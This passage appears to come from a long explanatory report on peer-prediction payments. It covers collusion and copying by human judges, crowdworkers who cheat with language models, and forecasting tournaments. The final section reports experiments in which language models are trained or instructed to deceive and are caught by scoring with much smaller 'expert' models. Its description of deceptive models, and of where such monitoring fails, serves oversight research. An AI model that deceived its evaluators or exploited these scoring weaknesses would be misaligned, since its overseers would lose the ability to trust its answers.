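The third and fourth rules stopped players from all giving the same answer, but players didn't switch to answering honestly. Under the third rule, more than half used a strategy close to choosing at random, possibly because the rule was hard to understand. In over 95 per cent of their randomly generated problems, Jurca and Faltings found payments that resisted coalitions of up to half the judges, but those results assume that judges work out what the payments imply.

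In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016) object that the task took almost no effort and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, as a real organiser would. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either candy. Gao, Mao and colleagues themselves conclude only that peer payments may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play. Players on a flat fee only had to look at a candy, but a reviewer would have to give up a day to read the plan, so honesty under flat pay might be much less common among reviewers.

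### Workers who all ask the same model

Workers who use the same language model can give matching, plausible answers without doing the task. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarizing task. Software that detects machine-written prose can't identify this cheating when the answer is only "favourable" or "unfavourable".

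Their remedy is for the organiser to ask a model the same questions, then compare reviewers' answers across different plans only when the model gave those plans the same label. Suppose two reviewers both report the model's verdict, and the model favours half of all plans. They always agree on the same plan and agree on different plans half the time, so the ordinary payment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Among the plans that the model calls "favourable", they also always agree on different plans, so the new payment is 1 − 1 = 0. If the model's verdict is unrelated to soundness, honest reviewers still earn 0.125.

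The score rewards only what people add to the model, so if the model were always right, even honest reviewers with independent signals would earn nothing. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for questions where human judgment is the standard, such as whether a comment is offensive.

They tested the assumptions with five language models on two sets of human labels, one for toxic comments and one for preferences between two chatbot answers. The strongest guarantee requires the organiser's run of the model to account for all the agreement between cheaters. This failed even when everyone used the same model, because separate runs still had something in common. A weaker condition requires two honest workers to agree more than two cheaters do, after accounting for the organiser's run. It held consistently when the organiser used the same model as the cheaters, and it is enough to deter workers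 who guess or copy the model's answer. It doesn't cover workers who do the task and then blend their answer with the model's, but few people would go to that trouble.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters and measured how often an honest worker outscored a cheater. On the preference data, the honest worker scored higher 85 per cent of the time with their method and 70 per cent with correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of mixtures, the rate was at most 43 per cent with correlated agreement, which is worse than guessing, and at most 77 per cent with their method. On the toxicity labels, their method improved the average rate by only one or two percentage points. It usually beat correlated agreement even when the organiser's model labelled only half of the questions.

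The cheaters here were programs following fixed rules, and the organiser knew which model they used. The method weakens when the organiser guesses the wrong model. The five models were GPT-4 and systems that were older or much smaller, so the finding that people agree in ways no model reproduces needs to be checked with current models.

### Deals between strangers

Explicit deals form in peer review at computer science conferences, where reviewers *bid* for the papers they would like to review. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes strangers who advertise on public platforms for partners, each offering to bid on the other's paper and give it a high score.

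Their model predicts that such a deal should fail if the two meet only once, however large the prize. Each reviewer's benefit depends on the partner's review of a different paper, so inflating a score takes effort and risks punishment but gains the reviewer nothing. Both can see this in advance, so neither has a reason to bid for the other's paper or to look for a partner.

The deals survive because the reviewers meet again. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and members of the groups where people find partners remember who kept their word. Suppose an inflated review is worth 10 units to its recipient, writing one takes 4 units of effort, bidding on a paper takes 0.3, and a bid leads to an assignment 30 per cent of the time. Each partner then spends an expected 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 = 1.5 units of effort a round and gains 0.3 ×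 10 = 3. The deal holds if partners value the next round at least half as much as the current one, after allowing for the chance that the relationship ends. If a language model cuts the effort of writing a review to 0.8, that threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, 68 per cent of reviewers could sustain a collusive deal when they wrote by hand, and 92 per cent could when a model helped. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but barely changed the average quality of accepted papers, so a conference that tracked only averages wouldn't notice it. Nobody has checked these figures against real data, because no conference publishes its bids.

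Agreement payments are easier to exploit than peer review, because the members of a ring don't need to trust each other. A member of the three-person coin ring who breaks the agreement loses money immediately, so the ring can last even if its members never meet again. But reviewers on the agency's panel could also trade favours, if each has a plan that another will judge later. Going by Xing and Brian's model, the agency could limit this by choosing a new panel every time and concealing who reviewed what, so that nobody can tell whether a partner kept the bargain.

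### Systems that pay for agreement with real money

Polymarket, a betting site, settles many disputes through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on what happened. Anyone can propose a result by staking a bond. According to Fortune (2024), others then have two hours to challenge it, and if they do, the token holders can decide. Voters who side with the final majority gain at the expense of those who don't.

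In March 2025 a $7 million market let traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March and that the market settled on "yes", although no official agreement existed. The bond was $750. Many users suspected that a large token holder had swung the vote. CryptoSlate's article *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relayed an allegation that one holder had used three wallets to cast about a quarter of the votes.

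Whether or not that allegation is true, the case shows how such a vote can fail even when the answer is public. A voter who reads the news and sees no deal, but expects "yes" to win, does better by voting "yes". A large holder makes that expectation reasonable, and so can influence more votes than they own. By using separate wallets, one person can also get around any rule that treats each account as a different person.

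The copying problem is clearest on Bittensor, a network that pays participants called *validators* to rate the work of AI services. Validators earn more when their ratings are closer to a consensus that gives more weight to validators with more money at stake. Suppose three validators with equal stakes rate a service 60, 70 and 80. The consensus is 70, so two of them miss it by ten points. A copier can wait for these ratings and submit the median, which matches the consensus exactly, without evaluating the service. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, last updated in August 2026, copiers who did this earned more for each unit of stake than honest validators.

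Bittensor publishes the ratings so that everyone can see that payments are fair, but this also makes copying possible. To limit copying, it uses *commit-reveal*, in which validators submit encrypted ratings that become readable only after a delay, so copiers have only old ratings to work from. Opentensor calculates that the delay has to reduce copiers' earnings substantially, because a copier who earns somewhat less than honest validators may still earn more than by handing the stake to one of them, who would keep 18 per cent of the return.

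The delay works only if the right ratings change in the meantime. According to Bittensor's documentation, if they don't, old ratings are accurate enough to copy at a profit. The right strategic judgment usually doesn't change that quickly. A plan that was sound in March, for example, is generally still sound in April. So if the agency reviews similar plans every year, reviewers can copy last year's published verdicts, no matter how well it seals this year's.

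### What the other defences cost

Sealing reports until all are submitted works well against copying within a single round. But it also prevents reviewers from learning from one another, so it is unsuitable for self-resolving markets and for teams under reciprocal scoring.

Anonymity makes it harder to arrange deals and return favours. It does not always prevent coordination, since the players who converged on gummy bears were anonymous. Anonymous judges also lack the reputations that reciprocal scoring depends on, and the agency has to verify identities itself, or one person may take several seats.

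Random pairing does little harm when every reviewer reads every plan. It does more harm when the agency also has to assign reviewers at random, because some experts will get plans outside their field. Xing and Brian cite an estimate that limiting the chance of any particular match reduces the quality of conference assignments by 5 to 15 per cent.

The agency could also divide the reviewers into two groups of five and compare people only across groups. Three friends in the same group would gain nothing from a shared coin. But if two are in one group and the third is in the other, the two earn 0.1 each, the same as they would by being honest, and the third earns 0.2 instead of 0.075. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, notes that dividing judges into groups can't prevent collusion between groups and that preventing all collusion is probably impossible. To use groups well, the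 agency has to know who is connected to whom.

An evaluator can also aim checks where coordination is most likely. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest making the chance of a check depend on the reports. Ten honest reviewers would be unanimous about 7 per cent of the time, while ten who all reported the result of the same coin flip would always be unanimous. An evaluator who checked only unanimous verdicts would therefore find such a ring quickly and rarely check an honest panel. However, a ring that knew the rule could avoid checks by having one member dissent.

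Choosing judges with different training and data is the only one of these defences that also reduces honest shared error, but peer payments discourage it by rewarding agreement. Suppose the agency adds a finance specialist who gets a favourable signal from 65 per cent of sound plans and 35 per cent of unsound ones. An engineer paired with the specialist earns 0.075 points for honesty instead of 0.125. At $800 a point, that is $60, which only just covers the cost of the reading. The engineer would earn far more if paired with a colleague who used the same rainfall model. An agency that wants varied judges must therefore pay them more for each point of agreement, or pay them on something other than agreement.

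## Checking whether a score tracks accuracy

Peer payments reward agreement, so an agency that relies on them needs to know whether its highest-scoring reviewers are also its most accurate ones. It can find out by trying the payments on questions that resolve within months:

1. The organiser picks questions that resemble the real one and gives all the judges the same set.
2. The organiser tells the judges that their pay depends only on the peer score.
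3. Before any question resolves, the organiser works out each judge's peer score.
4. When the answers arrive, the organiser works out each judge's average Brier penalty.
5. The organiser then measures how strongly good peer scores go with low penalties across the judges.

The judges need to answer the same questions because people tend to agree on easy questions and also get them right. If some judges had easier questions, they would tend to both agree more and be more accurate, even if the peer score had nothing to do with skill. Step 2 matters because a score may identify skilled people when nobody is trying to raise it, but stop doing so once people's pay depends on it.

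The test takes a lot of judges. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organiser needs about

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

The agency would need 85 judges to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and accuracy. With only ten reviewers, it would have that chance only if the correlation was about 0.79 or higher. A score with a correlation of 0.3 is a modest guide. If the agency used it to pick the higher-scoring of two reviewers, it would get the more accurate one about 60 per cent of the time (assuming that both measures follow a bell curve).

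The number of questions matters too, because luck affects a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose that 36 per cent of the variation in measured accuracy reflects skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.5 between peer score and skill will then appear as 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.3. With enough questions to remove the luck, the organiser could detect the correlation with about 30 judges instead of 85.

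### When honest reviewers end up in the wrong order

A truthful equilibrium doesn't guarantee that scores rank people by accuracy, partly because of chance. The agency's engineers are right 75 per cent of the time and its finance specialist 65 per cent, so under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule they average 0.125 and 0.075 points when paired with another engineer. But each payment is −1, 0 or 1, so an engineer has an 80 per cent chance of finishing ahead of the specialist only after about 280 payments each. If the agency could check their verdicts against outcomes, about 30 plans would give the same chance.

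More data won't make a score track accuracy if most judges share their evidence. Suppose nine reviewers all use one rainfall model, which is right 75 per cent of the time, while the tenth works independently and is right 90 per cent of the time. If everyone is honest, the nine average 0.47 points and the tenth averages 0.20. The tenth would score lower still by lying, so honesty is still an equilibrium, but the most accurate reviewer comes last no matter how many plans the group reviews. Kong's proof that peer scores can rank judges doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent signals.

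Burrell and Schoenebeck found in their experiments that theoretical guarantees of honesty only roughly predicted how well payments resisted strategic reporting. They also point out that a score can measure quality on different scales. It may only separate judges who are better than the median from those who are worse, rank them all, or also show how far apart they are. An agency that only wants to drop its weakest reviewers can use a much less informative score than one that wants to weight every opinion.

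### Scoring against the crowd

A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while another reports 0.5. The better forecaster gets the lower Brier penalty only when the event happens, so the worse one scores better 30 per cent of the time.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, which they call a proxy. If the proxy is exactly 0.7, the better forecaster gets a squared penalty of 0 and the other gets 0.04, so the better one always wins. In general, if q is the true probability and the proxy is right on average, a forecast of p has these expected penalties:

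- against the outcome, (p − q)² + q(1 − q);
- against the proxy, (p − q)² + the variance of the proxy.

Only the term the two penalties share depends on the forecast, so in the long run both rank forecasters in the same order. The proxy usually reaches that order sooner because its variance is smaller than q(1 − q). On data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found proxy scores competitive with ordinary ones when there were few questions. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intelligence agency that wants immediate feedback on a job candidate's accuracy, without waiting for outcomes.

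The suggested proxy is the crowd's average forecast, moved away from 0.5 because averages tend to be too cautious. The method therefore depends on the crowd being right on average. If the proxy is 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7, the worse forecaster in the example wins every time.

A related method, *surrogate scoring*, allows for errors in the stand-in. The organiser draws a "yes" or "no" from the other forecasters' average probability, estimates how often such draws are wrong, and corrects for it. Suppose they are wrong 20 per cent of the time in both directions. The corrected score is then

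[0.8 × (penalty if the draw is right) − 0.2 × (penalty if the draw is wrong)] / 0.6.

A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens has a Brier penalty of 0.09. The corrected penalty is −0.043 if the draw is "yes" and 0.623 if it is "no". Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, these average 0.09.

The organiser has to estimate the error rate from the forecasters' reports on many questions. This works if their errors are independent, but forecasters who share a bad source will agree, which makes the draws look more reliable than they are. The correction also adds noise, since the forecast in the example gets either −0.043 or 0.623, never the 0.09 it would get if scored against the true outcome.

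### Fourteen sets of human forecasts

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) is the largest comparison of these scores. It uses 14 sets of forecasts on yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. Four sets came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from the researchers who proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each set had 20 to 3,086 forecasters and 50 to 122 questions.

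Wang and colleagues first scored every forecaster in five ways without using the correct answers. The scores were correlated agreement, Kong's determinant payment, proxy scoring, surrogate scoring and a *peer truth serum*, which rewards matches more when the shared answer is rare. For each question, they then averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of people or the top ten, whichever was more.

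Averaged over the 14 sets, the Brier penalty was 0.145 for the plain average of everyone's judgments and about 0.11 for the groups selected by each of the five scores. These figures are on the scale from 0 to 1 used here, which is half the paper's. The group selected by Kong's payment did significantly better than the plain average on ten sets and significantly worse on one. About half of the people in one score's top 30 per cent were in the top 30 per cent on all five. Of those people, about 60 per cent were in the true top 30 per cent for accuracy, twice the share expected by chance.

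The choice of formula hardly mattered, but the choice of questions did:

| Set of forecasts | Majority right | Penalty, everyone's average | Penalty, selected forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, fourth set | 96% | 0.076 | 0.030 to 0.036 |
| Hybrid competition, second set | 86% | 0.092 | 0.094 to 0.098 |
| "Surprisingly popular" research, set 1b | 76% | 0.174 | 0.054 to 0.063 |
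| "Surprisingly popular" research, set 4a | 62% | 0.237 | 0.261 to 0.268 |

On the last of these sets, selection made the forecasts worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which gives a penalty of 0.25. An organiser couldn't have predicted this just from how often the majority was right, because on another set the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time and four of the five scores still improved the average.

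The gains on the Good Judgment sets also look smaller against a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues tried combining everyone's forecasts, without selecting anybody, and pushing the result away from one half, so that 0.70, for example, became 0.84. Across the four sets, this did about as well as plain averages of the selected forecasters. Selecting forecasters and also pushing their combined forecast away from one half did better than either method alone on three of the four sets.

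Selection helped least in the Hybrid competition, where people answered fewer questions, typically about 30. Lack of data may also help explain why Burrell and Schoenebeck's results were much less encouraging. Students in a course typically grade three to six submissions per assignment, so each payment is based on only a few comparisons. The agency's panel, with ten reviewers and one plan, has even less data.

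The natural alternative to a peer score is a track record. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho describe past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy in both *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021) and *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023). The 2021 presentation ranks it above intelligence, calibration and a habit of revising beliefs in small steps. A peer score is therefore most useful before any questions have resolved. It may still help afterwards because, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out, luck affects a short track record. Identifying skilled forecasters is worth some effort in either case, because recent work cited by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggests that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how the organiser collects or combines their forecasts.

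Most of this evidence doesn't cover step 2 of the test. The forecasters in these contests were trying to predict events, and researchers calculated their peer scores afterwards. Wang and colleagues' theorems likewise assume that everyone reports truthfully. The studies therefore show that peer scores can identify good forecasters among people who aren't trying to earn a high peer score. The 2021 reciprocal scoring experiment did pay people for matching a panel, but the panel was predicting events. Burrell and Schoenebeck also cite a classroom experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students who earned extra credit through a peer truth serum graded quizzes more accurately than students under simpler reward schemes. This is evidence about effort and honesty on questions with a marking scheme, which a six-year water plan doesn't have.

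### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used peer scores for questions that nobody can check for decades. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Some questions resolved within two years and others in 2100. Participants refined their forecasts and written arguments in teams over four stages, and could win money for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

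In the tournament covered by *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, participants answering questions about years after 2030 gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest reciprocal scores. The post describes reciprocal scoring as validated by past experiments, but the 2021 experiment used questions that resolved within a month, while this tournament asked about the rest of the century. The post also notes that little money was at stake on the extinction forecasts. For those, the organisers mostly relied on people with good records to say what they thought.

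According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, which the institute calls *intersubjective accuracy*, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Rose Hadshar, in a summary of the AI results written with the institute, compares the top fifth of reciprocal scorers in each group with the whole group:

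| Group | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100: all | Top fifth | AI causes extinction by 2100: all | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar says that if reciprocal scores track accuracy in general, these results would justify giving more weight to the lower estimates. She cites evidence that the scores correlate with accuracy over short periods, but says it is unclear whether they do over long ones.

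There are at least two other explanations. One is that superforecasters may know what other superforecasters think, because they are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They got better scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

The false consensus effect could also explain the pattern. Suppose the typical participant puts extinction from AI at 1 per cent, while one forecaster believes 0.3 per cent and another believes 20 per cent. Suppose also that each forecaster's guess at the typical view is the geometric mean of that view and their own. The first guesses 0.55 per cent, too low by a factor of 1.8, and the second guesses 4.5 per cent, too high by a factor of 4.5. The more worried forecaster gets the worse score whether or not AI turns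 out to be dangerous.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. Their own forecasts were also unusually extreme, but only over long periods. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk that an outcome would embarrass them fell.

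A participant's score also depended on whom the institute had recruited. Readers of the announcement noted that 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in these risks. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A different group of experts might have had a different median, and so different winners, even if the actual danger were the same.

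### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

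Similar overall accuracy hid different mistakes. Both groups had given low probabilities to the progress in AI that actually occurred, and superforecasters had given the lowest:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
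| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. On these questions, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

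Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median was perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but no more accurate than following the trend.

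The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to believe. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was significant. The study could have missed a weak correlation, however. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, a correlation would have had to be about 0.21 or more for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

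The questions may be part of the reason. Avital Morris, writing with the institute before the results were in, noted that people who disagreed strongly about existential risk often gave the same answers to the short-run questions. When two camps make the same forecasts, they get the same scores, whichever is right about 2100. So these 38 answers give little reason to prefer either camp, but the result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over long periods.

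The result does make the lower risk estimates of the best reciprocal scorers harder to interpret. If they gave lower estimates because they were better forecasters, the people with the best short-run records would probably have given lower estimates too, but there was no detectable difference. This makes it more likely that the pattern came from something else, such as participants projecting their own views onto others. The institute's summary doesn't report how well reciprocal scores predicted accuracy on the 38 questions, which would be the most direct test.

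### Agreement on a subject that is changing

The AI questions show how a score could pass the test on ordinary questions and then fail on the ones that matter. Suppose the institute had used reciprocal scoring for the MMLU result, with the superforecasters' 7.2 per cent as the target. A forecaster who gave 50 per cent would have got a squared penalty of 0.183, and one who repeated the panel's number would have got zero. Scoring against the actual outcome would have given the first forecaster a penalty of 0.25 and the second a penalty of 0.86.

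Most people expect a trend to continue, so while it does, forecasters who agree with the crowd are usually right. When the trend breaks, peer scores rank forecasters who missed the break above those who predicted it. Much of the evidence in favour of peer scores comes from questions where the crowd was usually right. In the Good Judgment sets, the majority was right between 90 and 96 per cent of the time.

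The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight, and whether they hold different views about the longer run. On one of the questions, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. Until then, there is little evidence about how accurate these forecasts are, which Hadshar says is true of long-range forecasts in general.

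The water agency can check its own scores for the same weakness before 2030. Suppose it tests its reviewers on 100 old plans, 90 from places where rainfall stayed the same and 10 from places where it changed. Most reviewers use the standard rainfall model and judge 80 per cent of the first kind correctly and 20 per cent of the second, or 74 per cent overall. A few use other methods and judge 70 per cent of each kind correctly. The majority will get higher peer scores and have better records, so the peer score will appear to track accuracy. But if the agency looks separately at the 10 plans from places where rainfall changed, it will find that reviewers in the majority typically got two right and the others seven.

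## Peer-based scores for language models: what the experiments show

The original form of peer prediction needs probabilities that nobody has for a one-off water plan. A language model can estimate them if the reviewers write out their opinions, because it can calculate how likely one piece of text is given another. Language models can also serve as the judges, which allows much larger experiments because they can answer thousands of questions in a day.

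### Scoring written reviews

In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method of Miller and colleagues around this idea. Suppose Ann and Ben each write a page about the plan.

1. A language model rewrites both reviews in one plain format, so that a shared writing style can't raise the score.
2. A second model reads Ann's review and calculates the probability of each successive word of Ben's.
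3. Ann's score is the sum of the logs of those probabilities.

The organiser doesn't need to know the prior or ask a second question. However, the honesty guarantee is approximate, and it weakens as the model's probabilities diverge from the true ones.

Ann could also raise her score by paraphrasing the plan's summary, since Ben will probably mention the same points. Another version of the method therefore gives the model the summary as well, so Ann's score rises only from what her review adds to it.

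Lu and colleagues tested both versions on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They replaced a human review with one that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about the same paper, and measured how far the score fell:

| Replacement | Model reads the summary | Average fall | Standard deviation | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
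| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

The last column follows from the previous two because the differences had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Differences of this size could encourage reviewers to work harder, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular review is good. Lu and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that the human reviews were better. That was reasonable for the models they used but is less safe for newer ones.

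In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues used the method to test how well language models write reviews. Their score takes the log-probability of Ben's review given Ann's and subtracts its log-probability without Ann's, which estimates the mutual information between the two reviews. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the best version of this score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades, compared with 0.54 for grades that GPT-4o gave the reviews directly.

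The direct grader was easier to manipulate. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the scores it gave. It also scored reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from a paper's abstract alone 0.72 standard deviations higher than human reviews of the whole paper. The peer score was 0.57 standard deviations lower for the abstract-only reviews than for the human ones.

Several large models outscored human reviewers when the scoring model was given only the abstract. Human reviewers came first when it was also given a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated. The models may therefore have led by repeating what the authors had already said. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison reviews need to include original human work. If GPT-4o had written all of them, it could get the top score because its review resembled its other reviews.

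### When the judges are language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (ICLR 2026) use the same subtraction to compare language models. The models being scored are the *participants*, and a separate model, which can be much weaker, is the *expert*.

1. Every participant writes an answer to the question.
2. The organiser picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.
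4. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).
5. The organiser repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's earnings as a source.

Suppose the expert knows that 55 per cent of the water agency's reviewers say "favourable", and that the share rises to 66.4 per cent when a colleague has said "favourable". A source who says "favourable" scores ln(0.664/0.55) = 0.19 if the target agrees and ln(0.336/0.45) = −0.29 if not. Honest reviewers average 0.032 over both signals, which is the mutual information calculated earlier.

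Before each test question, the expert sees three other questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn the target's habits. If all participants always say "favourable", a good expert will expect that answer without the source's help, and the source will get no reward, whereas the original method rewarded the lazy panel.

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first shows that if all participants and experts share a prior over what honest answers will be, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. Its proof relies on the data-processing inequality.

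The second theorem allows different priors, provided that everyone draws theirs independently from the same population and the priors don't differ too much. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln[(I + L)/ε + A/δ].

- I limits how much one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's.
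- L limits how far two priors can differ in the log-probability they give to the same answer.
- A is the number of possible answers.

If a question has four options and nobody ever gives any of them a probability below 0.01, I and L are each at most ln(0.97/0.01) = 4.6. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. (The proof refers to a version with ε squared, which would require many more.) Smaller numbers may be enough in practice, but most of the experiments used a handful of participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

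### Catching a model that lies

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. Participants wrote out their reasoning as well as their answers. Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to check the results, not to score participants.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. Four copies of the model then supplied answers for scoring, one of them under instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues made 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on grades from a model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

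However, three of the four copies were honest, so a truthful answer was usually scored on how well it predicted other truthful answers. The same training barely changed models that nobody had taught to deceive. It seems to have recovered what the model already knew without adding new knowledge.

Peer scores also detected deception when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Model judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceivers were only 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a false answer from the source does more damage to a weak expert's prediction of the target, because a weak expert has to rely on the source while a strong one can work out the answer alone.

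That explanation doesn't fit every result. The table shows how often the honest version of a Qwen2.5 model outscored a deceptive version of the same model:

| Expert | 7B participants | 3B participants | 0.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36B | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 44% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74% | 75% | 75% |

The 3B expert did at best slightly better than a coin flip, while the 7B expert did well even against much smaller models. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This still requires some correct answers, and it only works if the best expert on those questions is also good on the others.

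In most of these tests, the deceivers had been instructed to lie. Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback, and again found that weaker experts were better at detecting it. Scoring the full set of questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for a model judge.

### When the score stops tracking correctness

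A score that separates honest from deceptive answers may still say little about which answers are right. In a separate test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
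| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the 7B expert, answers with higher peer scores were more likely to be wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations are low when a continuous score is compared with a right-or-wrong outcome. This can't explain a negative correlation, and it only partly explains the low positive ones. If half of the answers were right and a normally distributed score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be 0.80.

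The results look better when each model's average score in a subject is set against its average accuracy there. The correlation is then 0.50 overall, but it varies widely:

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Even the high figures may partly reflect how easy the questions were. Qiu and colleagues also found that when one model outscored another in a subject, it tended to be more accurate in that subject. This is better evidence because both models answered the same questions.

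The score also depends on how many participants are lying. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B expert, a single liar scored below the honest copies, but two or three liars scored above them. A 360M expert was better at scoring honest copies above liars, though its results were mixed when three of the four were lying. With this smaller expert, a participant that switched from honesty to lying generally lowered its own score, even when most of the others were lying. So honesty can remain the better strategy for each participant even when liars score higher than honest participants.

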